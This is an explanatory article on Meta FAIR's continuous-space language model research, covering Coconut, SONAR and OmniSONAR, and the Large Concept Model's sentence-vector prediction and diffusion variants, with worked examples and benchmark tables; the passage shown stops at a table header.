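# Meta FAIR's research on language models that predict and reason in continuous spaces

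## What does it mean for a language model to work in a continuous space instead of in words?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all large ones, including those behind chatbots, produce one small piece of text at a time, and they usually work through a hard problem by writing out the reasoning. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Meta's FAIR lab and some of their collaborators published several designs that do part of this work in a continuous space. At certain points where an ordinary model has to choose words, these models instead pass along vectors, which are lists of numbers.

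FAIR is Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Yann LeCun founded it in 2013 (Fortune, 2025), and Rob Fergus was leading it in June 2026 (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). It publishes much of its research along with the code, and its stated goal is "advanced machine intelligence" (Meta, 2024).

Every modern language model already computes with continuous vectors internally. These designs differ from ordinary models in where the vectors can go, which is easiest to see by following an ordinary model through a single step.

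### One step of an ordinary model

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "At the end of the street, turn", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. Tokens are short, and in Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, they average 4.4 bytes, according to *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024). One byte stores one unaccented letter or a space.

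The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. It adds information about the token's position and sends the vectors through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer changes the vector at every position twice (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*). Attention adds a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at "turn" after the last layer.

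For the final operation, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, use this notation:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(Wh)

Here h is the last hidden state and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that token's row by h, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function then raises the number e to each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the final values are positive and sum to one.

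Suppose the vocabulary held only "left", "right" and "back", with scores of 2.08, 2.04 and 0. Raising e to each score gives about 8.00, 7.69 and 1.00, and dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06. The program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "left", it appends "left" to the text, looks up that token's embedding and repeats the procedure for the next token. Producing each token from all the earlier ones is called autoregression. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

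During training, the model makes the same prediction at each position in a real text. It receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the penalty would be −ln 0.46, or about 0.78, if the next token were "right", and about 2.81 if it were "back". Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum of these penalties, called the next-token loss or cross-entropy. Because the real text supplies every input in advance, the model can process all the positions of a passage at once during training, but it has to generate text one token at a time.

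### What choosing a token discards

In the example, the model had almost no preference between "left" and "right". Once the program picks "left", the next step receives the embedding of "left", just as it would have if the model had been nearly certain. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (He, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a hard projection, in which only one token's embedding goes back into the model, however the probability is spread.

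A procedure called soft thinking avoids the choice. It keeps the few most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and feeds back the average of their embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Give "left" the embedding (1, 0) and "right" the embedding (0, 1), and keep the top two tokens. The near-tie and a confident prediction then look like this to the next step:

| Probabilities of left, right, back | Vector fed back after choosing "left" | Vector fed back as a mixture |
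|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.05) |

The model loses less information than the table suggests, because later positions can still attend to the hidden states computed at "turn", which may well carry information about both directions. But attention in each layer uses only the output of the layer below. Only the matrix W uses the final hidden state, so the results of the whole stack can return to the bottom layer only through the chosen token. In the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that token conveys at most 16 bits because the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, while the hidden state is a list of 768 numbers.

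Whether a model does better with vectors than with words has to be tested, and switching to vectors without retraining has achieved little. He et al. tried soft thinking on two Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, across four multilingual reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 38.92% to 39.19% for the smaller model and from 63.28% to 63.33% for the larger. *CoTS* (2026), which proposes blending the chosen token with the mixture, suggests this is because a model trained on single tokens never received such mixtures in training, and a long run of them can lead to unstable or repetitive text. If that is right, a fair test of the idea has to train the model to use vectors as inputs as well as change how it generates.

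### Why written reasoning adds computation

In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can get a model to do this by training it on worked solutions, putting worked examples in the prompt, or adding an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Chain of thought raises accuracy on arithmetic and symbolic problems. Li and colleagues explain this improvement by how many operations the model can do one after another. They doubt that the information in the steps fully explains it, since worked examples help even when their steps are wrong.

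In one example task, a model must work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of swaps. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. A model with 12 layers that answers at once can perform only 12 layers of consecutive operations, however long the list is. If it writes down the order of the cups as it goes, each new token starts from results it has already worked out and gets a full pass through the layers. With 50 intermediate tokens, information can go through the layers 51 times in succession.

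Li and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If such a model answers directly, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of stages however large the input grows. If the model can generate T intermediate tokens first, and its embedding size grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can.

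The length of a chain of thought affects what a transformer can compute. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the chain adds little if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps is proportional to the input's length, the transformer can recognize every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can detect.

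These results concern what a model could compute with some parameter setting, which training might never find. So Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three seem to require consecutive steps: combining permutations (the cups problem), repeated squaring, and working out the output of a logic circuit. On these tasks, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed altogether, while models that wrote a chain succeeded once they had a few layers. The fourth task, modular addition, splits easily into parallel parts, and shallow models could do it without a chain.

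This argument also holds when the fed-back output is not a word. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a model that feeds its output back, in natural language or in latent space (the space of vectors in which it represents its work), sends signals from its deep layers to its shallow ones. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly on their own vectors, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can carry out any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Words are thus one way to get more consecutive computation out of a transformer, with the practical advantages that models can already use them and people can read them.

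### Four changes to the procedure

The projects intervene at four places in the procedure above.

- The input unit: the Byte Latent Transformer (December 2024) does away with the fixed vocabulary and groups raw bytes into patches of varying length.
- The thing predicted: the Large Concept Model, which Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, introduced in December 2024, predicts the embedding of the next sentence, which they call a concept, where an ordinary model predicts the next token.
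- The intermediate reasoning steps: Coconut (December 2024), the method of Hao and colleagues, feeds the last hidden state straight back as the next input and skips both the matrix W and the choice of a token.
- The training objective: LLM-JEPA, which Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, proposed in September 2025, adds to the next-token loss a second term for predicting the embedding of one version of some content from another, such as a piece of code from its description in English.

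The last of these is not strictly a FAIR project, since its listed affiliations are Atlassian, New York University and Brown University, but it applies the joint-embedding approach that LeCun championed at Meta to language models. FAIR had made its own change to the objective in February 2025 with *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, which supplements next-token prediction with "concepts". These are features extracted from the hidden states of another, already trained model, not sentences as in the Large Concept Model.

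The projects also vary widely in how far they move away from words. Coconut selects tokens only for the answer, not during the reasoning. The Large Concept Model generates a text as a series of sentence vectors, which a separate decoder turns into words. The Byte Latent Transformer still predicts one byte at a time, though its largest component works on vectors that represent whole patches of bytes. LLM-JEPA changes only how a model is trained, and the model generates text exactly as before.

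### The reasons the researchers gave

Barrault and colleagues wanted a model that plans above the level of words. Their example is a researcher preparing a fifteen-minute talk, who outlines the ideas instead of scripting each word. The wording will differ if the researcher gives the talk again, and even the language might, but the ideas will stay in the same order. They argue that a model with an explicit hierarchy of this kind is better suited to long, coherent texts, though they grant that ordinary models may be learning one implicitly. The example is weak evidence about what a transformer needs, because it shows how people prepare.

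The same example illustrates their hope that a model can work independently of any one language. The Large Concept Model works on embeddings from SONAR, an existing system that covers 200 languages in text, so a decoder can render one series of predicted sentences in any of them without the model repeating its work. Ordinary models may already do some of this. He and colleagues point to earlier studies in which the middle layers of multilingual models represent meaning in largely the same way whatever the language, and the differences appear in the final layers, just before the model outputs a token in a particular script. If so, ordinary models already contain the shared meaning, and the Large Concept Model is trained to predict it directly.

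Hao and colleagues wanted to make reasoning more efficient. They claim that most tokens in a written chain of reasoning serve only fluency, while a few require difficult planning, and that a model spends nearly the same computation on each. Pagnoni and colleagues make a similar point about text in general. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy after the "M".

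Tokens clearly differ in difficulty, but it is less certain that the ones serving fluency are wasted. The model runs all its layers at a "therefore" just as it does at a number, and later positions can attend to what it computed there. Hao and colleagues themselves cite work in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, improved results on problems that split into parallel parts, although filler does not add consecutive steps as a chain of thought does. They also cite brain imaging in which language regions stay largely inactive while people reason. That may be a good reason to try reasoning without words, but a language model, unlike a person, has learned nearly everything it knows from text.

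## Can a whole sentence be stored in one vector and read back?

The Large Concept Model predicts sentence embeddings, which are useful only if they can be turned back into text. FAIR's concept models rely on SONAR to do this. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) presented SONAR sixteen months before the Large Concept Model, as a tool for translation and for matching sentences across languages. Most ordinary English sentences come back with the same meaning and nearly the same words. SONAR is less reliable when the vector has small errors, as vectors predicted by a model usually do.

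### One vector between the encoder and the decoder

SONAR started as NLLB, a Meta translation model for 200 languages. NLLB has an encoder and a decoder, each with 24 transformer layers. The encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per token. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time, and at every step it uses cross-attention to take a weighted mix of all the encoder's vectors. A long sentence therefore gives the decoder more vectors to use than a short one.

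Duquenne and colleagues put a bottleneck between the encoder and the decoder. They average the encoder's output vectors entry by entry, and the decoder attends only to that average. According to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), the averaged vector has 1,024 entries, however long the sentence is. The decoder has also learned how sentences usually go, so it can fill gaps with likely words. Duquenne and colleagues point out that good output therefore doesn't prove the vector held all the information.

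They trained the two halves together on translated sentence pairs, with a penalty made of three terms:

penalty = translation + 0.1 × squared error + 0.01 × denoising

The translation term is the next-token loss on the correct translation, given only the source sentence's vector. If a French sentence and a Swahili one must both decode to the same English sentence, the easiest solution is to give them similar vectors. But a deep decoder can also learn to map distant vectors to the same English sentence, so this term does not guarantee that translations get similar vectors.

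The squared-error term directly penalizes the squared distance between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector. Alone it would be useless, because the encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every sentence the same vector. The other two terms prevent this because they require the decoder to tell sentences apart. For the denoising term, the encoder receives a corrupted copy of a sentence and the decoder has to restore the original, which trains the encoder to store detail.

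### Exact wording against shared meaning

The three terms pull in different directions, and two measurements show how.

The first measure is auto-encoding BLEU. Researchers encode a sentence, decode the vector in the same language and compare the result with the original. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the original, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the output is too short. A perfect match scores 100. The measure is strict. If the decoder replaces one word in the middle of a ten-word sentence with a synonym, the shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and the score drops to about 66.

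The second measurement is similarity search. For each sentence, the test finds the English sentence whose vector points in the most similar direction, and counts an error if that is not the correct translation. The error rate is called xsim. A harder version, xsim++, adds decoy English sentences with a changed name, number or causal relation.

Duquenne and colleagues trained versions with different terms. These are their averages over 200 languages:

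| Training terms | Auto-encoding BLEU | BLEU for translation into English | xsim++ errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying, equally weighted | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and squared error | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3% |
| All three terms (SONAR) | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2% |

The second row is nearly conclusive evidence that one vector can hold a whole sentence. When the model was trained to copy sentences, the vector kept nearly every word. But the encoder then represented each language differently, so translations no longer had similar vectors. SONAR gives up most of that word-for-word accuracy so that sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors in every language.

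Duquenne and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by freezing the encoder and further training only the decoder, on random points between a sentence's vector and its translation's. Auto-encoding BLEU rose from 32.4 to 41.7. The vectors had not changed, so they already contained information that the first decoder had not used.

In similarity search, SONAR beat the two leading systems of the time, Meta's LASER3 and Google's LaBSE. On the 98 languages that all three cover, its xsim++ error rate was 9.3%, compared with 15.4% for LaBSE and 27.5% for LASER3. Without xsim++'s decoys, all three had error rates of 1.5% or less. Over all 200 languages, SONAR's xsim++ error rate was 15.2%, compared with about 36% for each of the others, but this comparison is less fair because LaBSE supports only 109 languages.

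### Adding speech

Duquenne and colleagues added speech with a teacher-student method. The teacher, the finished text encoder with its weights frozen, encodes the transcript of a recording. They trained a new speech encoder, the student, to produce the same vector from the audio by minimizing the squared error between the two vectors.

SONAR's text decoder is never trained on vectors from speech, yet it can translate them. It averaged 25.3 BLEU when translating spoken sentences from 36 languages into English, compared with 24.5 for Whisper Large v2, an OpenAI model trained directly on speech translation. SONAR's lead comes from languages in which Whisper is weak, such as Swahili (23.5 against 7.6), and Whisper scored higher on German and French. Still, the result is good evidence that a SONAR vector carries the content of a sentence separately from its original form. By the time of the Large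 Concept Model, SONAR accepted speech in 76 languages.

### Cutting documents into sentences

A concept model trains on documents split into sentences, but web text often has missing punctuation or odd formatting. Barrault and colleagues compared two programs for splitting the text. SpaCy applies rules, while Segment any Text (SaT) uses a trained model that estimates, at each token, the probability that a sentence ends there. They also made a version of each that caps sentence length. When a sentence exceeds the cap, SpaCy cuts it at punctuation and SaT at the next most probable boundary.

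Barrault and colleagues used both programs to split 10,000 documents, about 500,000 sentences, then encoded and decoded every piece and computed auto-encoding BLEU. Both programs did clearly worse without a cap on the length of each piece, especially on sentences of more than 250 characters. With a cap of 200 characters, SaT had a small but consistent advantage, and the researchers used it to prepare the training data.

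A "concept" in the Large Concept Model is therefore sometimes only part of a sentence. Duquenne and colleagues illustrate SONAR with a news sentence about a Canadian professor of medicine, full of names and titles. The decoded sentence has every name intact and three small changes: "chair" becomes "chairman", "cautioned" becomes "warned" and "early days" becomes "early stages". The original is 225 characters long, so the cap would split it in two.

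### A decoder for imperfect vectors

Barrault and colleagues also trained a new English decoder. They took a sample of the text meant for their concept models, added random noise to its SONAR vectors, and trained the decoder to produce the original text anyway. They then gave both decoders clean vectors and measured auto-encoding BLEU:

| Decoder | Flores (translation benchmark) | CNN/Daily Mail (news) | Gutenberg (books) | C4 (web text) |
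|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Noise-trained | 88.0 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

These scores are for English and are not comparable with the averages over 200 languages. BLEU heavily penalizes even a single synonym, so a score of 88 means that most sentences come back almost word for word. The noise may not explain all of the improvement, because the new decoder was also trained further on English text of the right kind. The gain was smallest on Flores, whose carefully edited sentences are closest to the text SONAR was built for.

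### Which sentences break

A decoder that works on exact vectors may still fail on nearby ones. Barrault and colleagues call an embedding fragile if a small change to it destroys the meaning of the decoded text, and they measure this as follows. They encode a text fragment and rescale the vector so that all its entries have comparable ranges. They then mix it with random noise:

noisy vector = √(1 − α) × original vector + √α × noise

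The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. At α = 0.1, for example, the mixture is about 0.95 times the original vector plus 0.32 times the noise. The researchers undo the rescaling, decode the noisy vector and score how similar the resulting text is to the original text. A fragment's fragility is minus the average of that score over all noise levels and random draws, so a higher value means a more fragile fragment.

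Meta FAIR researchers sampled 50 million text fragments, added noise to their vectors at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and decoded the results. They scored the decoded text's similarity to the original with BLEU and with a separate text encoder, mGTE, which is more forgiving of paraphrase. BLEU fell faster as the noise grew, which suggests that exact wording is lost before meaning. Both scores fell markedly more slowly with the noise-trained decoder, so the fragility is partly due to the decoder and can be reduced by training.

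Some fragments were much more fragile than others, partly because of their length. Long sentences lost only 1–2% in ordinary reconstruction but much more under noise. Splitting them doesn't always help, because a cut in the wrong place can leave short pieces that are more fragile than the whole sentence. Short technical phrases were also more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length.

The most fragile 5% consisted largely of links, references, unique identifiers, numbers and text that switches between languages. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR's training data contained little of this or that its tokenizer handles it badly. Web addresses and serial numbers may also be fragile because they have no paraphrases. A vector close to that of a sentence about the weather probably decodes to a paraphrase of it, but any error in an address or number produces a different one.

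SONAR reconstructs links, references and numbers surprisingly well from their exact vectors. But a concept model has to predict the vector, and Barrault and colleagues warn that the factual accuracy of sentences containing them may easily suffer. A test that uses only exact vectors would miss this problem.

Checking the decoded text could catch some of these failures. Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, found that certain entries of a SONAR vector are especially sensitive to disturbance and can indicate that decoding has gone wrong. They built an accurate detector based on consistency across successive rounds of encoding and decoding, and also tried to repair bad vectors by changing the sensitive entries. A consistency check needs no reference text, so it could be used on a newly predicted sentence, which has no original to compare it with.

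### What a translation space offers a model that predicts

Translation requires a vector that keeps a sentence's meaning and discards its original language. A concept model benefits from both properties, but other properties of SONAR suit such a model less well.

One problem is that SONAR's vectors may not capture how loosely related sentences connect. Barrault and colleagues say that SONAR is trained to get the local geometry right, placing sentences with nearly the same meaning close together, with no special guarantees for sentences that are only loosely related. A model that predicts the next sentence depends on these looser relations, such as the one between "The kettle boiled" and "She poured the tea". SONAR was also trained on rather short sentences, unlike much of the text used to train language models.

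Another difficulty is that most sentences in a large body of text occur only once, whereas a token-level model sees the same tokens repeatedly. A more abstract embedding would help by treating similar sentences as the same, but it would also lose names and numbers, which many tasks need. In the experiment with plain copying, the embeddings preserved nearly every word but shared little between languages. SONAR's compromise between abstraction and detail was tuned for translation, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the best one for prediction.

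Barrault and colleagues considered training the encoder together with the model that uses its vectors, but kept SONAR frozen. They argue that joint training is harder and might not produce a space shared across languages unless all the training data were multilingual. Freezing SONAR was sensible for a first attempt, but it makes the Large Concept Model a test of SONAR as much as of sentence prediction. They concluded that the approach needs a better embedding space.

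### OmniSONAR

In March 2026 FAIR released a successor, OmniSONAR, which Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) describe in *Omnilingual SONAR*. It still gives each sentence 1,024 numbers, but its encoder and decoder come from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model, instead of a translation system. Training has five stages:

1. The encoder and decoder learn to translate among 200 languages, with full cross-attention.
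2. The single-vector bottleneck goes in, and a contrastive term joins the translation term. It rewards the encoder for placing a sentence closer to its translation than to other sentences.
3. Training continues with decoys written by a larger Llama model. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", one decoy inserts "not" and another changes the number of units.
4. The finished encoder, now frozen, acts as teacher to a copy of itself, which learns more than 4,200 language varieties.
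5. A speech encoder learns 177 spoken languages from transcribed recordings. One model handles all of them, where SONAR had a separate one for each language.

The training data also include program code and mathematical expressions, paired with descriptions in ordinary language.

In short trial runs, Janeiro and colleagues measured how much each main part of their training method contributes. With the contrastive term alone, the xsim++ error rate was 16.2%. Adding the decoder and its translation term cut it to 9.0%, and adding the decoys cut it to 7.1%. So training a decoder to translate from the vector teaches the encoder distinctions it doesn't learn from comparing vectors. With squared error in place of the contrastive term, as in SONAR, the rate was 12.5%.

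The full model makes far fewer similarity-search errors than SONAR:

| Test | SONAR | OmniSONAR |
|---|---|---|
| Flores, with decoys (201 languages) | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| BOUQuET, a benchmark of mixed subjects (177 languages) | 32.2% | 16.4% |
| Bible (1,560 languages) | 68.7% | 3.9% |
| Speech, with decoys (36 languages) | 17.7% | 10.1% |

The Bible result shows the largest improvement, but it is the least informative about the quality of the space because OmniSONAR's extension added 1,420 of those languages and its training data included Bible texts. The other three rows, where errors fell by between 40% and 60%, are a better guide.

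Decoding improved too. Janeiro and colleagues retrained the decoder at the end, partly to suit models that predict sentence vectors, and FAIR has since built one such language model, Spectrum, on OmniSONAR's vectors. Janeiro and colleagues scored translation into English with chrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words. On Flores, OmniSONAR scored 55.4, compared with 52.9 for SONAR and 55.8 for a three-billion-parameter NLLB model that uses full cross-attention. The bottleneck therefore now reduces translation quality very little, at least for single sentences. But these tests start from the exact vector of a real sentence. FAIR would need to repeat its SONAR noise test on OmniSONAR to find out whether links and numbers also survive a slightly wrong vector.

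## How does the Large Concept Model predict the next sentence?

The Large Concept Model writes a document one sentence at a time. At each step it takes the SONAR vectors of all the sentences so far and outputs a vector for the next one. It can't assign a probability to every possible next sentence, as an ordinary language model does for tokens, because there are far too many. Barrault and colleagues tried several ways of predicting a vector instead, and the quality of the text depended heavily on which one they used.

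### From a document to vectors and back

Suppose the model has to continue a story of ten sentences. The segmenter and the frozen SONAR encoder turn the story into ten vectors. An input layer rescales their entries, then multiplies each vector by a matrix to fit the width of the transformer. The transformer processes the ten vectors much as an ordinary model processes ten tokens. An output layer then converts the result back to SONAR's width and scale, which gives the predicted SONAR vector for sentence eleven.

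The model adds this vector to its input and predicts sentence twelve from eleven vectors. The frozen SONAR decoder can produce all the text at the end, so the model never needs to turn its own sentences into words before predicting the next one. But any error in a predicted vector becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

An ordinary language model stops generating when it picks an end token. The Large Concept Model has no tokens, so Barrault and colleagues added the sentence "End of text." to every training document. During generation, the program compares each new vector with the vector of that sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It stops when the similarity exceeds 0.9. It also stops when a new vector is that similar to the previous one, which catches a model that has begun to repeat itself.

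Sentences in the training data averaged 27 tokens, so the model's input is about 27 times shorter than a token model's. But the vectors take much more storage than the text. An average sentence has 88 characters, or about 88 bytes in English, while the 1,024 numbers in its vector take 2,048 bytes at 16 bits each. Barrault and colleagues computed all the vectors before training, and each terabyte of text became 15 to 20 terabytes of vectors. This let them load over 20,000 sentences per second per GPU, compared with 300 to 400 if the GPU had to encode them during training.

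### Base-LCM and the averaging problem

The simplest variant, Base-LCM, is a standard transformer trained to minimize the squared distance between its predicted vector and the vector of the sentence that actually came next:

penalty = ‖predicted vector − true vector‖²

This works badly when a text could reasonably continue in several ways. Say a story reads "Maya opened the letter", and in the training data half of such stories continue with "She burst into tears" and half with "She laughed out loud". Let the vectors have only two entries, with tears at (2, 0) and laughter at (0, 2). The model has to output a single vector before it knows which sentence comes next:

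| Predicted vector | Penalty if she cries | Penalty if she laughs | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), tears | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 2), laughter | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1), halfway between | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The halfway point has the lowest average penalty, although it doesn't match the meaning of either sentence. For any number of possible continuations, the average penalty equals the spread of their vectors around the mean, plus the squared distance from the prediction to that mean. The model can reduce only the second part, which is zero when it predicts the mean. *Semantic Flow Regularization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this as a formal result and notes that the mean may lie in a region with few real examples.

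A token model doesn't have this problem. After "She", it can give "burst" and "laughed" a probability of 0.5 each, and the program then picks one.

Barrault and colleagues found signs of averaging in Base-LCM's predictions on C4, a collection of web text. On average, these predictions were 0.204 from the true next sentence, closer than those of any other variant. Predictions from Two-Tower, one of the team's diffusion models, were 0.265 away. The team then decoded each predicted vector into text and encoded that text again, which replaced the prediction with the vector of an actual piece of text. Base-LCM's distance rose to 0.261, while Two-Tower's fell slightly, also to 0.261. Base-LCM's lead had come entirely from vectors that didn't match the text they decoded to, as one would expect if they were averages of several sentences.

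### Diffusion

Image generators face a similar difficulty, since many different pictures fit the description "a dog on a beach". Many of them use diffusion, in which a model learns to remove noise from data and then generates new data by starting from pure noise. Barrault and colleagues applied this to sentence vectors. In training, they mix the true next vector with random noise:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

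Here x₀ is the true vector, ε is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The weights α and σ satisfy α² + σ² = 1, so one grows as the other shrinks. The team used the same kind of mixture to test how fragile SONAR vectors are. The model receives the noisy vector, the noise level and the preceding sentences, and predicts x₀. The penalty is again the squared distance between the prediction and x₀.

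To generate a sentence, the program starts from a random vector. The model predicts the clean vector, and the program moves the noisy vector part of the way towards that prediction, adds a little new noise, and repeats the process at a lower noise level. The models trained with 100 noise levels, but using more than 40 steps for generation brought little further improvement.

Because the penalty is still a squared error, the best prediction is still an average, as *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (2026) notes about such models in general. But it is now an average over the sentences that could have produced this particular noisy vector, and as the noise falls, fewer sentences could have. Here is one possible run for Maya's letter, with probabilities calculated from the equation above:

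| Stage | α and σ | Noisy vector | Probability of tears | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 1 | Any | 0.50 | (1, 1) |
| Middle | 0.71 and 0.71 | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.91 | (1.81, 0.19) |
| Near the end | 0.95 and 0.32 | (1.7, 0.3) | Over 0.99 | (2.00, 0.00) |

The first prediction is the same useless average that Base-LCM would output. By the middle of the run, the vector has moved by chance closer to tears, and later predictions push it further in that direction until the result is a real sentence. A different random start would have led to laughter. Peng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. An ideal model reproduces the full range of possible outcomes if it starts from a random point, but only their average if it starts from a fixed one.

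Diffusion reduces the averaging problem but may not remove it. *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* warns that a denoiser of limited size can lower its squared error by outputting a vector that lies between the possible answers.

### Making the model follow the context

A sentence can be perfectly clear and still have little to do with the story. To strengthen the influence of the preceding sentences, Barrault and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for images. During training, the model has to do without the context in a random 15% of cases, so it learns to predict both with it and without it. During generation, it makes both predictions at every step and the program combines them. For models that predict the clean vector, *Understanding the Quality-Diversity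 Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives this formula:

guided prediction = U + s × (C − U)

U is the prediction without context, C is the prediction with context, and s sets the strength of the context's effect. If U is (0.5, 0.5) and C is (1.0, 0.4), the context has moved the prediction by (0.5, −0.1). With s = 3, the setting in the main experiments, the program triples that movement from U and gets (2.0, 0.2).

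Ho and Salimans found that guidance improves individual images but reduces variety. Barrault and colleagues found that, with sentence vectors, stronger guidance ties each new sentence more closely to the preceding text. But it also makes the model paraphrase that text more and moves its predictions further from the true next sentence.

### One tower or two

The team built two diffusion models that differ in how they combine the context with the noisy vector. One-Tower puts both into a single 32-layer transformer and marks each vector with its noise level, which is zero for the context. To train on every sentence of a document at once, the team enters each sentence twice, once noisy and once clean, and lets the model attend only to the clean versions of earlier sentences.

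Two-Tower divides the work between a five-layer contextualizer, which processes the preceding sentences, and a 13-layer denoiser, which cleans up the noisy vector. The denoiser uses cross-attention to draw on the contextualizer's output, and the noise level adjusts the strength of each of the denoiser's operations. Splitting the model this way saves computation because only the denoiser has to run again at each step. With 40 steps, Two-Tower runs 5 + 40 × 13 = 525 layers for each new sentence, compared with 40 × 32 = 1,280 for One-Tower, not counting the second prediction that guidance requires. Two-Tower also needs less memory for long documents, which is why Barrault and colleagues chose it for their later seven-billion-parameter model.

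### Building a sentence from codes

A third approach, Quant-LCM, brings back something like a vocabulary by using vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. A single codebook would have to be impossibly large to represent sentences precisely, so Barrault and colleagues used a series of them. The first codebook gives a rough approximation of the vector, and each later one approximates the remaining error.

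*SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) used residual vector quantization to compress audio. This method finds the codebook entry nearest to a vector, then uses a second codebook to approximate the remaining error. For example, if the entry nearest to (1.8, 0.3) in the first codebook is (2, 0), the remaining error is (−0.2, 0.3). If the entry nearest to that error in the second codebook is (−0.25, 0.25), the two entries sum to (1.75, 0.25), which reduces the error to 0.05 in each coordinate.

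Barrault and colleagues built Quant-LCM's 64 codebooks, each with 8,192 entries, from 15 million English sentences. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, choosing one entry takes 13 bits, and representing a sentence with one entry from each codebook takes 64 × 13 = 832 bits. A single codebook with the same precision would need 2⁸³² entries.

Storing SONAR's 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,384 bits, about 20 times as many as the codes take. The codes are still larger than the text, since an average sentence of 88 characters takes about 704 bits, and they lose a lot of the wording. With all 64 codebooks, auto-encoding BLEU reached only about 70% of its value for the original vectors, although further training of the decoder on quantized vectors improved this. The codes are useful because they turn predicting a vector into a series of choices from short lists.

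Barrault and colleagues tried two versions, both built like One-Tower. Starting from a vector of zeros, each adds one codebook entry at a time until it has used all 64 codebooks:

- Quant-LCM-d gives each of the 8,192 entries in the next codebook a probability, just as an ordinary model does for tokens, and trains with cross-entropy.
- Quant-LCM-c predicts the target vector with a squared-error penalty. The program then adds the entry closest to what is still missing, or draws one at random with nearer entries more likely.

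Quant-LCM gets around the averaging problem by choosing randomly between entries, and developers can adjust the randomness with the same settings they use for tokens. But the method needs 64 choices for every sentence, more than twice the 27 tokens in an average one. Barrault and colleagues attribute Quant-LCM's limited results partly to the SONAR space, which was not trained to be easy to quantize. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) also uses discrete units, but its model predicts "concepts" that cover a few tokens each instead of whole sentences. The model's advantage over a baseline grew as the training texts became longer.

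### The comparison at 1.6 billion parameters

To compare the designs, Barrault and colleagues trained a model of each design with about 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Training took 250,000 steps on 32 A100 GPUs, with about 229,000 sentences per step. They then tested the models on four sets of texts, where each model predicted every next sentence from the real sentences before it.

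Researchers usually score language models by the probability they give to the real text, but these models don't all produce such a probability. Barrault and colleagues therefore measured the distance to the true vector, before and after the round trip through text, along with two other quantities. Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences in the batch that lie further from the prediction than the true next sentence does. Mutual information measures how well the predicted sentence fits its context. GPT-2 computes the log-probability of the sentence with and without the ten real sentences before it, and the score is the gain per token from adding them. The results on C4 were:

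| Model | Distance to true vector | Distance after round trip | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
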